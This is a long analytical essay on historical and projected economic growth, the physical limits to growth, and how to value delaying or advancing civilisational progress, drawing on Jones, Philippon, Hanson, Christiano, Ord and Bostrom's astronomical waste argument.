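A is the stock of ideas and R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the number of researchers is constant, A keeps rising but its growth rate falls towards zero. Steady growth requires a steadily growing number of researchers. Since researchers cannot make up an ever-larger share of the population, income per person grows in the long run at a rate proportional to population growth.

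Jones cites strong evidence that ideas get harder to find. The density of transistors on computer chips doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but by 2010 each doubling took 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s. That implies a β of about 0.2. For the US economy as a whole, β is about 3, so ideas there get harder to find much faster as technology improves.

Most of the 2 percent growth in the United States since the 1950s came from changes that cannot continue forever. Jones divides it up roughly as follows:

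| Source of growth | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More years of education | 0.5 |
| Better use of people's talents and other resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

Of these sources, only population growth can raise income per person indefinitely. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, growth in income per person would eventually settle at about 0.3 percent a year, or lower if population growth slowed. Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the figures for research and better use of talent are especially uncertain. If he is roughly right, the steady 2 percent growth of the last century came mostly from several temporary changes that happened to add up to a stable rate.

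In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) doubts that growth was ever exponential. He studies total factor productivity, which is output after allowing for the amounts of labour and capital used. If US productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 every year. That was 2.5 percent of its level at first, but only about 1 percent after 60 years. A straight line fitted to data from 1947 to 1983 predicts the next 36 years well, while an exponential curve fitted to the same data ends up much too high.

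Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compare straight-line and exponential growth in 23 countries. The straight line does better in most of them, and the exponential's ten-year forecast errors are 30 to 60 percent larger. The economists say they can reject strong upward curvature but not a weaker curve between the two.

Output per worker still curves upwards in Philippon's account, because more productive economies also build up more capital. If capital receives a third of income, output per worker is proportional to productivity to the power 1.5. This is a form of power-law growth, so the effect of a delay fades. If all progress stopped today for 300 years and then resumed, a world without the halt would have 1.6 times as much output per worker after a thousand years, but only 1.05 times as much after ten thousand.

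However, Philippon also finds that the yearly increase became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, bending the line each time. He links the last two changes to new technologies such as electricity. In his long series, the yearly increase grows ninefold in 1930, but the series also switches that year from British income per person to American productivity. In American data alone, it grows only about three and a half times. The bends make his account more like Hanson's than it first appears, with straight lines in place of exponentials. They also mean that we cannot predict the next bend by extending the current line.

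### Whether AI could restart the acceleration

If growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer produced extra people, something else that output can buy might take the place of people. Davidson suggests AI systems that can do the work of employees and researchers. More ideas would raise output, more output would pay for more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas. Growth should then accelerate as it did before 1880, unless the difficulty of finding new ideas rises extremely quickly. Davidson adds that many models designed for the recent era of steady growth predict explosive growth if machines can substitute closely enough for people.

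He defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year and considers it plausible by 2100, but far from certain. He also thinks stagnation is highly plausible. The two forecasts are consistent, because Jones's model predicts slower growth if the number of researchers stops rising and much faster growth if AI systems can be researchers.

Economists are more doubtful. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, every expert thought it at least 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. But the survey gave them only twentieth-century growth rates and did not mention advanced AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would expect if AI could replace researchers.

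Recent objections focus on bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe production as a set of tasks in which the weakest links hold back the rest. If a product takes 100 hours of work, two of which are programming, it would still take 98 hours if programming became instant.

Computers are the main historical example. Conversable Economist quotes Charles Jones's observation that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times more productive. The US economy kept growing at about 2 percent throughout.

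Automation accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti. They estimate that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have, so automating a task speeds up improvement at that task. But growth in the whole economy speeds up only when few slow tasks remain. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that AI must first take over the vast majority of these weak links, which delays the large gains.

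The main disagreement is over how long a delay this means. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) quotes Jones and Tonetti's projections that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040, equivalent to a two-year lead at 2 percent growth, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that even this is too slow, and expects at least 30 percent by then because automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

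The bottleneck argument is mainly about timing, since Jones and Tonetti don't rule out a growth explosion and their critics don't deny that weak links exist. A bottleneck could hold growth down permanently only if some essential task were never automated.

Bottlenecks also affect how much is lost by delaying AI. Suppose software could do all office work by 2035, but robots could not do the remaining physical work until 2060. Holding back the software for ten years would forgo the gains it would have brought in the meantime, but would not postpone the acceleration in growth unless it also slowed the work on robots. Delaying the robots by ten years would postpone the acceleration by the full ten years, because they arrive last.

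### How many years half of output is worth

When an economy grows exponentially, losing half of its output sets it back by one doubling time, which is about 35 years at 2 percent growth and was about nine centuries in Hanson's farming era. The table shows how much a fixed delay reduces output at different growth rates, using Hanson's doubling times except in the third row.

| Economy | Setback from losing half of output | Output lost to a ten-year delay |
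|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.003% |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.8% |
| Growth of 2 percent a year | 35 years | 18% |
| Industry at full speed | 6.3 years | 67% |
| The next mode | About 2 weeks | Almost 100% |

A ten-year interruption in growth would now reduce output by almost a fifth, though farmers would hardly have noticed one. The 35-year doubling time fits income per person in rich countries. Total world output has recently doubled in about 20 years, because the population has grown and poorer countries have been catching up.

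These setbacks would last this long if people regained lost output at the normal rate of growth. After a war or an epidemic, however, survivors who still have the old knowledge can often rebuild faster than their ancestors built, so the setback may be shorter.

Under hyperbolic growth with Roodman's value of B, an economy that loses half its output is set back by about 47 percent of the time left until the date when the model's output becomes infinite. If that date is 2047, the setback would have been about 490 years in the year 1000 and would be about 10 years in 2026.

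Under Philippon's linear growth, by contrast, a delay of fixed length reduces output by a smaller and smaller percentage, because each year's growth is a smaller share of the total. In 1947, losing half of its productivity would have set the United States back 20 years. The same proportional loss would set it back about 60 years now, and a thousand years from now it would set it back about 560. Jones's model also points towards smaller losses, because at long-run growth of 0.3 percent a year, a ten-year delay lowers income per person by about 3 percent.

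### What the data can decide

The record shows fairly clearly that growth sped up around the time of the Industrial Revolution and that it has not kept speeding up in recent decades. Growth probably also sped up with farming, though the evidence for that is much weaker. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with steady acceleration, which seems fair. The data fit a few large jumps in the growth rate at least as well.

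Too few transitions have occurred to show what usually happens in one. Hanson's forecast of a doubling time measured in weeks rests on three past changes in growth rate, or two if we leave out the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population.

Distinguishing one growth curve from another takes a long time, even with modern data. Philippon calculates that telling a straight line from an exponential takes at least ten years even in an idealised case with very little noise and a known starting rate of 2 percent. In the comparison he made with Callum Jones and López-Salido, American data from 1890 onwards did not clearly favour either form until the late 1960s. If AI changes the growth rate, establishing the shape of the new curve could take decades, unless the change is very large.

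The historical record cannot support a forecast over millions of years. Its rough estimates cover twelve thousand years, about 0.001 percent of the billion years for which Earth may remain habitable, and the period of steady modern growth is even shorter. A curve that fits the whole record can still fail soon after the record ends. Hanson thinks that once economies double every few weeks, or even every two years, they will very likely reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades.

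## Limits to growth and the date of the end

Growth at today's rate can last for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth stays habitable, whichever curve best fits the past. If growth then stops at a plateau, a delay in the transition can at most shorten the time distant generations spend there. Whether it does depends on what eventually ends civilisation and whether the delay postpones that end too.

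### How long growth can continue

Hanson argued in *Limits to growth* (2009) that present growth rates cannot last another 10,000 years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) quotes his calculation. If the world economy doubles every 15 years, it will double 667 times in 10,000 years, multiplying output by about 10^200. Our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms and holds most of the matter within a million light years. Each atom would therefore have to support 10^130 times today's world output, which is the output of 10^140 people if the world population is roughly ten billion.

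Christiano repeated the figure of 10^140 in 2014, but for an economy growing at 1 percent of its current rate for 1 percent of the Sun's remaining lifetime. Those inputs give growth by a factor of roughly 10^10,000. At a hundredth of Hanson's rate, the economy doubles every 1,500 years, so it would double about 33,000 times in 50 million years, which is 1 percent of the Sun's remaining five billion years. The error does not weaken the argument, because the correct number makes continued growth even less plausible.

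The table shows how long growth could continue at various rates before each atom in the galaxy had to support one present-day person, or the whole of today's world economy.

| Growth rate | One present-day person per atom | Today's world economy per atom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% a year | 690,000 years | 810,000 years |
| 2% a year | 7,000 years | 8,100 years |
| Doubling every 15 years | 3,000 years | 3,500 years |
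| 30% a year | 530 years | 610 years |
| Doubling every two weeks | 8 years | 9 years |

Even at 0.02 percent a year, a hundredth of the modern rate in rich countries, growth would reach these levels in less than a million years. In most rows, growth would reach its real limits sooner, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and nobody could collect its atoms in a few thousand years.

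Energy use runs into limits even earlier. Center on Long-Term Risk describes a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumes that energy use grows 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold per century. Within 350 years, people would have to cover all of Earth's land with solar panels. They would need the Sun's entire output after about 1,350 years, and the output of every star in the Milky Way after 2,500. Fusion power would not help, because any source that kept up with this growth would have to produce more power than the Sun after 1,400 years. But economies can also grow by getting more value from each unit of energy, so Hanson's calculation about value per atom matters more here.

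The economist Bryan Caplan questioned that calculation on the economics website Econlib in 2009. He imagined a universe containing one person and one superb virtual reality machine, in which that person lives as a god. If experiences can be that good, perhaps a few atoms could support enormous value. Hanson doubts that virtual experiences could be good enough. If value rose in proportion to income, people should prefer a one in 10^139 chance of a life at 10^140 times subsistence income to the certainty of an ordinary life, and hardly anyone would. If well-being instead rises with the logarithm of income, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, and Caplan's machine adds only as much as about 465 doublings.

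Hanson concludes that within a million years, economic growth must fall below the rate at which populations could grow. In his later book *The Age of Em*, quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he says that another million years of growth at the last century's rates would multiply the economy by 10^3,000. That figure is too low, since even 2 percent a year would give about 10^8,600.

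These limits rule out lasting exponential growth, but they do not guarantee that total output will plateau, because a civilisation that spreads through space can keep adding new material, perhaps with the total growing roughly as the cube of time. The limits are better evidence that life in any one place will eventually stop improving, which Christiano's argument requires.

### Why faster progress might not help distant descendants

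Christiano argued in 2013 that faster progress changes how soon we arrive and not where we are going. His essay of the following year gives the reasoning in more detail. It responds to a popular argument that progress has made people's lives much better, so contributing to progress must be very valuable for the future as a whole. His reply has five steps:

1. Better technology improves people's lives at the time and makes further technology easier to develop.
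2. These two effects explain why progress and well-being have risen together, so the historical record gives no reason to expect some further benefit.
3. Economic, technological and social progress all have limits, and a long-lived society will come close to them long before it ends.
4. From then on, people live in a "saturated" world, where earlier progress has almost no effect on their quality of life.
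5. Faster progress today therefore changes when distant descendants reach the plateau, and not how well they live there.

As an example, he imagines magically replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People living between 1800 and 1900 would have had much better lives. After that, everything would have happened as it did, but a century sooner. The living standards of 2026 would have arrived in 1926, and nobody alive in the year 1,000,000 would be able to tell the difference.

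Christiano thinks progress is extremely important for people alive now. He accepts that it should be a dominant concern for someone who cares only about the next 100 years, and perhaps even the next 500. He also thinks that society underestimates the benefits of progress. He calls his disagreement with supporters of progress painful, because slower growth would hurt living people and their children.

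He adds that he could have made the same argument in 1500, and that nothing since then has counted against it. This is true, partly because the argument makes no distinctive prediction until progress stops improving people's lives. The evidence for it comes from the physics behind the third step, which is strong, rather than from economic history.

One reader of the essay objected that replacing 2015 with 2016 removes a year of present conditions but may also add a year in the saturated world, which would be well worth it if that world is vastly better than ours. The reply in the discussion was that starting earlier brings only a very small fraction of extra resources within reach, so most of our long-term influence comes from changing the chance of having a long future at all. That may be right, but on this view an earlier start can still have lasting value. How much depends on when the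 saturated world ends, which Christiano's argument does not specify.

### Dangers that come by the calendar

Christiano's argument also assumes that people cause almost all the problems that could permanently change the future. If so, faster progress brings the problems forward at almost the same rate as the solutions. Another reader objected that the timing of asteroids, supervolcanoes and contact with aliens doesn't depend on progress, and that a more advanced society is more likely to survive them. Such events are rare, but over a long enough period one of them is almost certain.

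Christiano put the chance of any of these events happening at less than 0.01 percent a year. He considered alien contact by far the least likely, because aliens would have to arrive within a period of perhaps 10,000 years out of hundreds of millions. The reader replied that even 0.01 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent if progress continues for 1,000 years.

Christiano answered that if the danger disappears once society reaches a certain level of development, reaching that level a year sooner removes one year of risk, or 0.01 percent, whether getting there takes a century or 10,000 years. He thought that work aimed directly at such disasters, for example preparing for sudden changes in climate, would almost certainly achieve more than the same effort spent on general progress.

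This answer works well for one extra year of progress, but over 300 years, a risk of 0.01 percent a year adds up to about 3 percent. A 300-year delay takes up only 0.00003 percent of a billion-year future, so the risk is 100,000 times the share of time lost. Ord puts natural extinction risk lower, at less than 1 in 1,000 per century, because humanity has already survived about 2,000 centuries. If the risk is closer to the rate implied by a typical species lifespan of a million years, it adds up to 0.03 percent over 300 years, which is still 1,000 times the share of time lost.

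Dangers that arise with the passage of time, regardless of progress, could therefore account for most of the long-run harm from a delay, but only if progress eventually removes them without creating worse ones. Ord doubts that it will, since progress seems to have added more extinction risk than existed naturally.

### How Ord values an earlier arrival

Ord treats the question as a comparison of areas. Let v(t) be value per year at time t, where t = 0 is the present and t = τ is the end of humanity's future. Value per year is v₀ now and v_τ at the end.

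An *advancement* of δt years moves the whole future curve δt years earlier, so the new curve is

v*(t) = v(t + δt).

It is the opposite of a delay. To find what it is worth, Ord divides the area under the original curve, continued a little past the end date, into three pieces:

- A is the value of the next δt years.
- B is the value from then until the original end date.
- C is the value of the δt years after the end date, if civilisation had carried on.

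The original future is worth A + B. With a fixed end date, the advanced world skips A, goes through B sooner and then has time for C. Its future is worth B + C, so the advancement changes total value by C − A. For a small shift, A is about v₀ × δt and C about v_τ × δt, which gives

change in value ≈ (v_τ − v₀)δt.

If progress drives the end, the end comes δt years sooner as well, and there is no time for C. The future is worth only B, so

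change in value = −A ≈ −v₀δt.

In his essay for Forethought, Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

Fixed ends include the Sun burning out, an asteroid impact and a supervolcanic eruption. Progress-driven ends include nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence. The end could also be something other than extinction, such as a permanent global dictatorship that made life worse than it is now. The same question would arise about whether progress determines when the dictatorship begins.

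Ord doesn't try to say which kind of end is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. The historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives doesn't establish whether it also brings the end forward. He thinks economists overlooked the problem because their models usually assume an infinite future. In these models, people in each year can borrow a benefit from the next year forever, which reminds him of a Ponzi scheme.

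For a delay of d years, the signs reverse. If the end date is fixed, the delay causes a loss of about (v_τ − v₀)d, the same estimate used for the plateau. If progress determines when the end comes, the delayed world still goes through the whole original path and has d extra years at the present level, a gain of v₀d.

That gain exists only if present value is positive. One reader of Ord's essay argued that the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives, and that progress will eventually end such farming. If so, v₀ is negative, and a delay is bad even when it postpones the end, because it adds bad years. Ord replied that this could well be correct, although it differs greatly from the usual case for progress.

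### A 300-year delay under each kind of end

Suppose value per year is now 1 and will rise to a plateau of 1,000 that lasts a billion years. The whole future is then worth about a trillion times as much as the present year.

| End date | Effect of a 300-year delay | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Loss of 299,700 | 0.00003% |
| Progress-driven | Gain of 300 | 0.00000003% |

If the end date is fixed, the delayed world trades 300 years worth 1,000 each for 300 years worth 1 each. If progress determines the end date, the delayed world gains 300 years worth 1 each and loses none of the years worth 1,000. The length of the climb to the plateau doesn't matter, because it is the same in both worlds.

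It is hard to see how progress could determine when a billion-year plateau ends, since nothing progresses during the plateau. The best example is probably the depletion of a fixed stock of resources, which would start later if progress were delayed. Weapons and other dangerous technologies are more likely to end civilisation while value is still growing, which would make the future much shorter. Suppose value grows by 2 percent a year from a present level of 1, and civilisation destroys itself on reaching 100, after about 230 years. The whole future is then worth about 4,950. A delay that adds 300 years at the present level increases that total by 6 percent, but would add a far smaller percentage to the value of a billion-year future.

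### Large shifts and fast growth

Ord meant his formulas for small shifts. If value changes by less than 5 percent a year, their estimates of A and C are accurate to within 5 percent for an advancement of up to a year. He expects most real advancements to be days long, since an advancement of a full year might take a year of effort from everyone alive.

Over 300 years, estimates from the formula v₀ × δt can be far off. Suppose value starts at 1 and grows by 2 percent a year until it reaches the plateau of 1,000, which takes about 345 years. The next 300 years are then worth about 20,100, but the formula gives 300. With a progress-driven end, an advancement of 300 years loses 20,100 because it skips three centuries of growth, whereas a delay of the same length gains only 300 because the added years are at the present level.

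At 30 percent a year, value reaches the plateau in 23 years, so the next 300 years are worth about 280,300. With a fixed end, a 300-year advancement gains only 19,700, about a fifteenth of what the formula predicts, because people would have spent most of the skipped years on the plateau anyway.

The formula can also fail at the far end of the curve. If value grows by 2 percent a year right up to a fixed end, the last 300 years are worth only about 50 times the final year, because most of them come before the highest values. Multiplying the final year by 300 overstates the loss from a delay about sixfold. For a long delay with a fixed end, it is safer to use the exact area:

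loss = ∫ v(t) dt − v₀d, with the integral taken from τ − d to τ.

### Why the length of the future matters so little

The middle of the future, B, appears in both worlds and cancels out, so the value of an advancement or a delay depends only on what happens near the two ends. If the end date is fixed, a delay therefore causes the same loss however long the plateau lasts. If the plateau were a thousand times higher, the loss would be about a thousand times larger. A longer future increases the loss only if it lets civilisation reach a higher level, as when value grows exponentially until the end.

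The value of reducing extinction risk, by contrast, rises with the length of the future. Ord estimates that if the future lasts a million years, advancing progress by one year is about as valuable as raising the chance of surviving present dangers by one part in a million. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. By the same method, a 300-year delay in a billion-year future with a fixed end does as much harm as lowering the chance of survival by about one part in 3.3 million.

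A permanent speed-up can also have effects that grow with the length of the future. Ord writes it as v*(t) = v(γt), where γ is slightly above 1. If v̄ is average value per year over the original future, a speed-up changes total value by

- about (v_τ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ)τ with a fixed end
- −v̄(1 − 1/γ)τ with a progress-driven end.

Both formulas contain τ, the length of the future. If the end date is fixed, a speed-up helps only if the final year is better than the average one. If progress determines when the end comes, a speed-up gives civilisation less time at each level of progress. A slow-down has the opposite effects.

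If value rises in a straight line from zero to 1,000 over a billion years, and the end is fixed, a 1 percent slow-down loses about 5 billion in total value, more than 16,000 times as much as a 300-year delay would. If value instead follows the 345-year climb to a plateau, the same slow-down adds only three and a half years to the climb and loses about 3,000, a hundredth as much as the delay. But if the date of the end depends on progress, the slow-down adds 10 million years on the plateau, a gain of about 10 billion. A slow-down can therefore be better or worse than a delay, and its effects are very large if progress continues for most of the future or if the slow-down postpones the end by the same percentage.

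Ord also considers a temporary advancement. If the advanced world returns to its original schedule when value per year has reached v_e, the gain is about (v_e − v₀)δt. The date civilisation ends doesn't affect this gain, because by then the two worlds are the same. The gain is largest when the advancement lasts until value per year peaks and then disappears. Similarly, if a delayed world catches up on the plateau and both worlds end on the same date, the delay loses 299,700, the same as in the example with a fixed end.

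### When the kind of end is uncertain

Nobody knows whether humanity's end will be fixed or progress-driven, but the formulas can combine the two. Let p be the probability of a fixed end. The expected loss from a delay of d years is

p(v_τ − v₀)d − (1 − p)v₀d = (pv_τ − v₀)d.

A delay is bad in expectation if p, the chance that the end date is fixed, is greater than v₀/v_τ, the value of a present year divided by the value of a final year. In Ord's example, final years are ten times as good as present ones, so a 10 percent chance of a fixed end is enough to make progress worth advancing. If value levels off at 1,000 times its present level, a 0.1 percent chance is enough. With that plateau and a 50 percent chance of a fixed end, the 300-year delay has an expected loss equal to the value of 149,700 present years.

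The end date might also depend only partly on progress, so that a 300-year delay postpones the end by less than 300 years. With a plateau of 1,000, the delay is beneficial only if it postpones the end by more than 299.7 years. If the postponement is shorter, the value lost by spending less time on the plateau exceeds the value gained during the delay.

These results favour progress more than Ord's neutral tone might suggest, but they depend on the final years being far better than the present ones and on the delay having no effect on p.

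*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a reply to Ord, defends progress in a similar way. It argues that a civilisation that lasts until an outside event destroys it, on a date that progress does not change, has probably spread widely, governed itself well and survived for a long time. Such futures should therefore contain more value than those in which progress brings the end forward, so if the two are equally likely, we should act as though the end date is fixed. The essay concludes that slowing down is better, however, if progress-driven ends are 15 times as likely and fixed-end futures are only 10 times as valuable.

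The counter-case compares the total value of the two kinds of future, which is the wrong comparison for a pure delay because a delay only exchanges years at one end of the curve for years at the other. At odds of 15 to 1, the probability of a fixed end, p, is one sixteenth, so a delay is bad whenever a final year in a fixed-end future is worth more than 16 present years. The total value of futures with a progress-driven end does not affect this calculation. The essay's warning that faster progress could make a progress-driven end more likely is a stronger objection, because that would change p, and a very small change in p can outweigh 300 years on the plateau.

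One reader of Ord's essay argued that the effects of actions taken today fade within a few centuries at most, as the measurable effects of health programmes do. Ord replied that a health programme doesn't move the whole of civilisation forward. If the world of 999 had already been as it was in 1000, we should expect the technology of 2025 to arrive in 2024, because the calendar does not determine how people live. This reply is convincing for the imagined case, but a real policy is unlikely to shift everything by the same amount.

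Another reader reported the view that a society that stops advancing will before long decline. Ord does not address this, since he compares earlier progress with later progress and accepts that progress may be better than stagnation. In the 300-year case, lower living standards during the wait would add little to the loss. If they averaged half the present level, a delay with a fixed end would lose 299,850 instead of 299,700. Decline would matter much more if it made society less able to survive a disaster, or to resume its progress afterwards.

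### Discounting and risk during the wait

Pure time discounting makes the kind of end almost irrelevant when the end is far away. Discounted at 1 percent a year, the future with a 345-year climb and a billion-year plateau is worth about 6,200 today. A 300-year delay reduces that to about 400, even if it also postpones the end by 300 years. Without discounting, a delay that postponed the end would be a small gain, but discounting makes the extra years at the end worth practically nothing.

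Discounting does not remove the problem of an end caused by progress when that end might be near. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model in which extinction risk rises with consumption. In this model, extinction is eventually certain, and faster growth driven by AI shortens humanity's expected lifespan. A planner acting for society tolerates very little existential risk if each doubling of consumption adds less well-being than the one before, however much AI speeds up growth. If the benefits of extra consumption shrink more slowly, the planner accepts more risk, and the amount depends more on how much growth increases. The future level of well-being matters similarly in Ord's formula for a fixed end, where the value of progress arriving sooner depends on how much better the final years are than the present ones.

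So far, a progress-driven end has meant one that a delay postpones by exactly the length of the delay. Ord points out that each stage of development may instead carry some risk for every year that civilisation spends in it. An advancement would then avoid the risk from the years it skips, and all later risks would come sooner without being larger. This could make the advancement good even though every risk depends on the stage of development.

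Delaying the transition exposes the world to its present risk of extinction for longer. Let r be the yearly risk of extinction during the wait, v₀ the value of each extra year, and V the value of the future after the wait. For small risks, waiting d years gains about v₀d from the extra years and loses about rdV from the added risk, so the delay is worthwhile only if r is less than v₀/V. In the example, V is a trillion times v₀, so a risk of one in a trillion per year is enough to cancel the gain. The natural extinction risk implied by a typical species lifespan is about a million times higher.

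The result changes if the danger comes from the transition itself rather than from the time spent before it. If a new technology has a 10 percent chance of destroying civilisation on first use, waiting 300 years to use it leaves that chance at 10 percent, unless people spend the time making it safer.

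## The cost of delay when most value lies in space

The plateau in these examples could be on Earth alone. But the Milky Way has about 200 billion stars, and if our descendants settle even a small share of them, nearly all the value of the future will lie in space. A late transition would then also delay settling space. Bostrom argues in *Astronomical Waste* that every year of delay loses an enormous number of potential lives.

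### Lives lost per century

Most of the energy that stars give off goes to waste, since nobody is there to use it. Bostrom estimates how many people it could support in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumes that

- the supercluster has about 10^13 stars
- with very advanced technology, a planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform 10^42 operations a second
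- simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second.

Each star could then support 10^25 simulated people, and the supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay loses 10^38 lives, which he converts to about 10^29 a second.

He also gives an estimate that doesn't depend on simulated people. With 10 billion biological humans around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people, and the loss would still exceed ten trillion lives for each second of delay. He considers both figures cautious. Milan Ćirković had earlier estimated the loss at 10^46 or more lives per century of delay, but he assumed that a civilisation could use all the wasted energy, and no known technology comes close to that.

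The lives lost to delay are lives that never begin, rather than deaths. They count as a loss on any view that adds up the good in different lives and gives later lives full or nearly full weight. Someone who holds such a view need not be a utilitarian, and could value knowledge, friendship or beauty as well as happiness. The argument also assumes that the extra lives would be worth living.

By this calculation, settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost anything else a person could achieve. Bostrom still concludes that safety matters far more than speed.

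### Ten million years for one percentage point

Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could realistically change the date of settlement by years or decades. Bostrom therefore claims that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He doesn't show the calculation, but assuming that every year has the same value gives the same result.

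Suppose a civilisation realises value v every year for T years and ends on a fixed date. Value per year before settlement is negligible by comparison. A delay of d years loses v × d, and one extra percentage point of survival gains 0.01 × v × T. The two are equal when

d = 0.01 × T.

If the future lasts a billion years, d is 10 million years. The value per year cancels out, so this exchange rate between delay and risk is the same whether the supercluster could hold 10^38 people or 10^23.

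The formula assumes that survival is otherwise nearly certain. If humanity had only a 50 percent chance of surviving, a delay would lose half as much expected value, and raising that chance by one percentage point would offset a delay of 20 million years. If a delay also postponed the end by the same number of years, it would lose no value, so the same gain would justify a delay of any length.

### If only existing people count

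Bostrom reaches a different conclusion for person-affecting views, which consider only the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway. On these views the 10^38 lives don't count, because nobody is worse off for never having been born. Extinction would still be terrible, since it would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. But he considers this loss comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk becomes one very important aim among several.

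Bostrom then considers whether some people alive today might live to see space settled, if medicine can stop ageing. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1 percent. If a person can keep gaining from a longer life and greater mental powers, even a 1 percent chance of living billions of years is worth a great deal. Speed then matters much more, because people who die of old age in the meantime miss those years. Someone with this view has to weigh those deaths against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in a 2026 paper.

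When six billion people were alive, one percentage point of extinction risk meant 60 million expected deaths, close to the number of people who died in the world each year. If advanced technology could have prevented nearly all ordinary deaths, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would have justified a delay of about one year instead of 10 million years.

### The exchange rate under other growth curves

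Bostrom's figure also depends on value staying constant. For any curve with a fixed end, a short delay loses roughly the value of the final year multiplied by the length of the delay. One percentage point of survival is therefore worth a delay of about

0.01 × total value ÷ value of the final year.

The table applies this to a billion-year future, again assuming that survival is otherwise nearly certain. The last column shows the drop in the chance of survival that would be as bad as a 300-year delay.

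| Value per year | Total value, in final years | Delay worth one percentage point | Fall in survival as bad as a 300-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 billion | 10 million years | 0.00003 points |
| Logarithm of exponentially growing output | 500 million | 5 million years | 0.00006 points |
| Cubic | 250 million | 2.5 million years | 0.00012 points |
| Proportional to output that grows 2% a year without end | 50 | 6 months | 99.8 points |

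Under cubic growth, total value rises with the fourth power of time, so a delay of d years out of T leaves (1 − d/T)^4 of the total. This is 99 percent when d is about 2.5 million years. If value is instead the logarithm of exponentially growing output, it rises in a straight line and total value rises with the square of time, so a delay of about 5 million years leaves 99 percent.

Unending 2 percent growth gives an exchange rate 20 million times smaller than Bostrom's, but such growth is physically impossible. It would multiply output by about 10^8,700,000 over a billion years, whereas the number of atoms in the galaxy would limit growth after about 8,100 years. If growth stopped then and value stayed level for the rest of the billion years, the exchange rate would return to almost exactly 10 million years.

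The impossible case still shows how much the rate depends on how long a civilisation spends near its final level. Growth of 2 percent for only 1,000 years may well be possible. It would multiply output by about 500 million, and if an outside event then ended civilisation, total value would again equal about 50 final years. One percentage point would then be worth six months of delay, or 12 days if growth were 30 percent. Anyone who expects civilisation to end while it is still growing quickly should therefore care much more about timing than Bostrom does.

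### Why settlement grows roughly with the cube of time

Cubic growth is the most realistic of these curves for a civilisation that is still spreading through space. Settlers may multiply quickly around each new star, but they eventually use up its resources, and further growth has to come from settling new stars. If the frontier moves outward at a steady speed s, after t years the settled region is a sphere of radius st and volume (4/3)π(st)³. If stars are evenly spread, the number inside the sphere grows with the cube of time.

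Stars are unevenly spread close to home. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) uses one cubic curve for the Milky Way and a much lower one for the space beyond. At a tenth of the speed of light, settlers would pass the edge of the galaxy after about 1.3 million years. The number of settled stars would then take tens of millions of years to double.

The speed of travel also affects Bostrom's example. The Virgo Supercluster has a radius of about 55 million light years, so settling it at a tenth of the speed of light would take 550 million years, more than half of a billion-year future. If the stars were evenly spread, value would grow with the cube of time for 550 million years and then stay constant for the remaining 450 million. A one-percentage-point increase in the probability of survival would then be worth about 5.9 million years of delay.

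### Galaxies that move out of reach

Over many billions of years, the expansion of the universe breaks the cubic pattern. Ord (2021) works out how this affects a civilisation that sets out late in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Gravity holds the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group together, but the space between such groups is expanding at an accelerating rate. A traveller heading for a distant galaxy has further to go the longer the trip takes. Even light that leaves today can never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away.

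That limit encloses about 20 billion galaxies. Measured on today's scale, its radius shrinks by about one light year every year, and about three galaxies slip out of reach for good. As a share of the total volume, this is one part in 5 billion a year. By Ord's estimates, longer delays would leave the following shares of today's reachable galaxies within reach:

| Delay in setting out | Share still within reach |
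|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only the Local Group |

A civilisation that starts expanding 300 years later loses about 0.000006 percent of the galaxies it could otherwise have reached. If it expands at the speed of light, that is some 900 galaxies. At a tenth of the speed of light, it could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, so the same percentage is about one galaxy.

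Ord thinks the percentage lost to delay is usually what matters, and sees little reason to hurry. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a successful launch by one part in 5 billion, or made the ships faster by a third of that. The smaller gain in speed is enough because the reachable volume rises with the cube of the speed.

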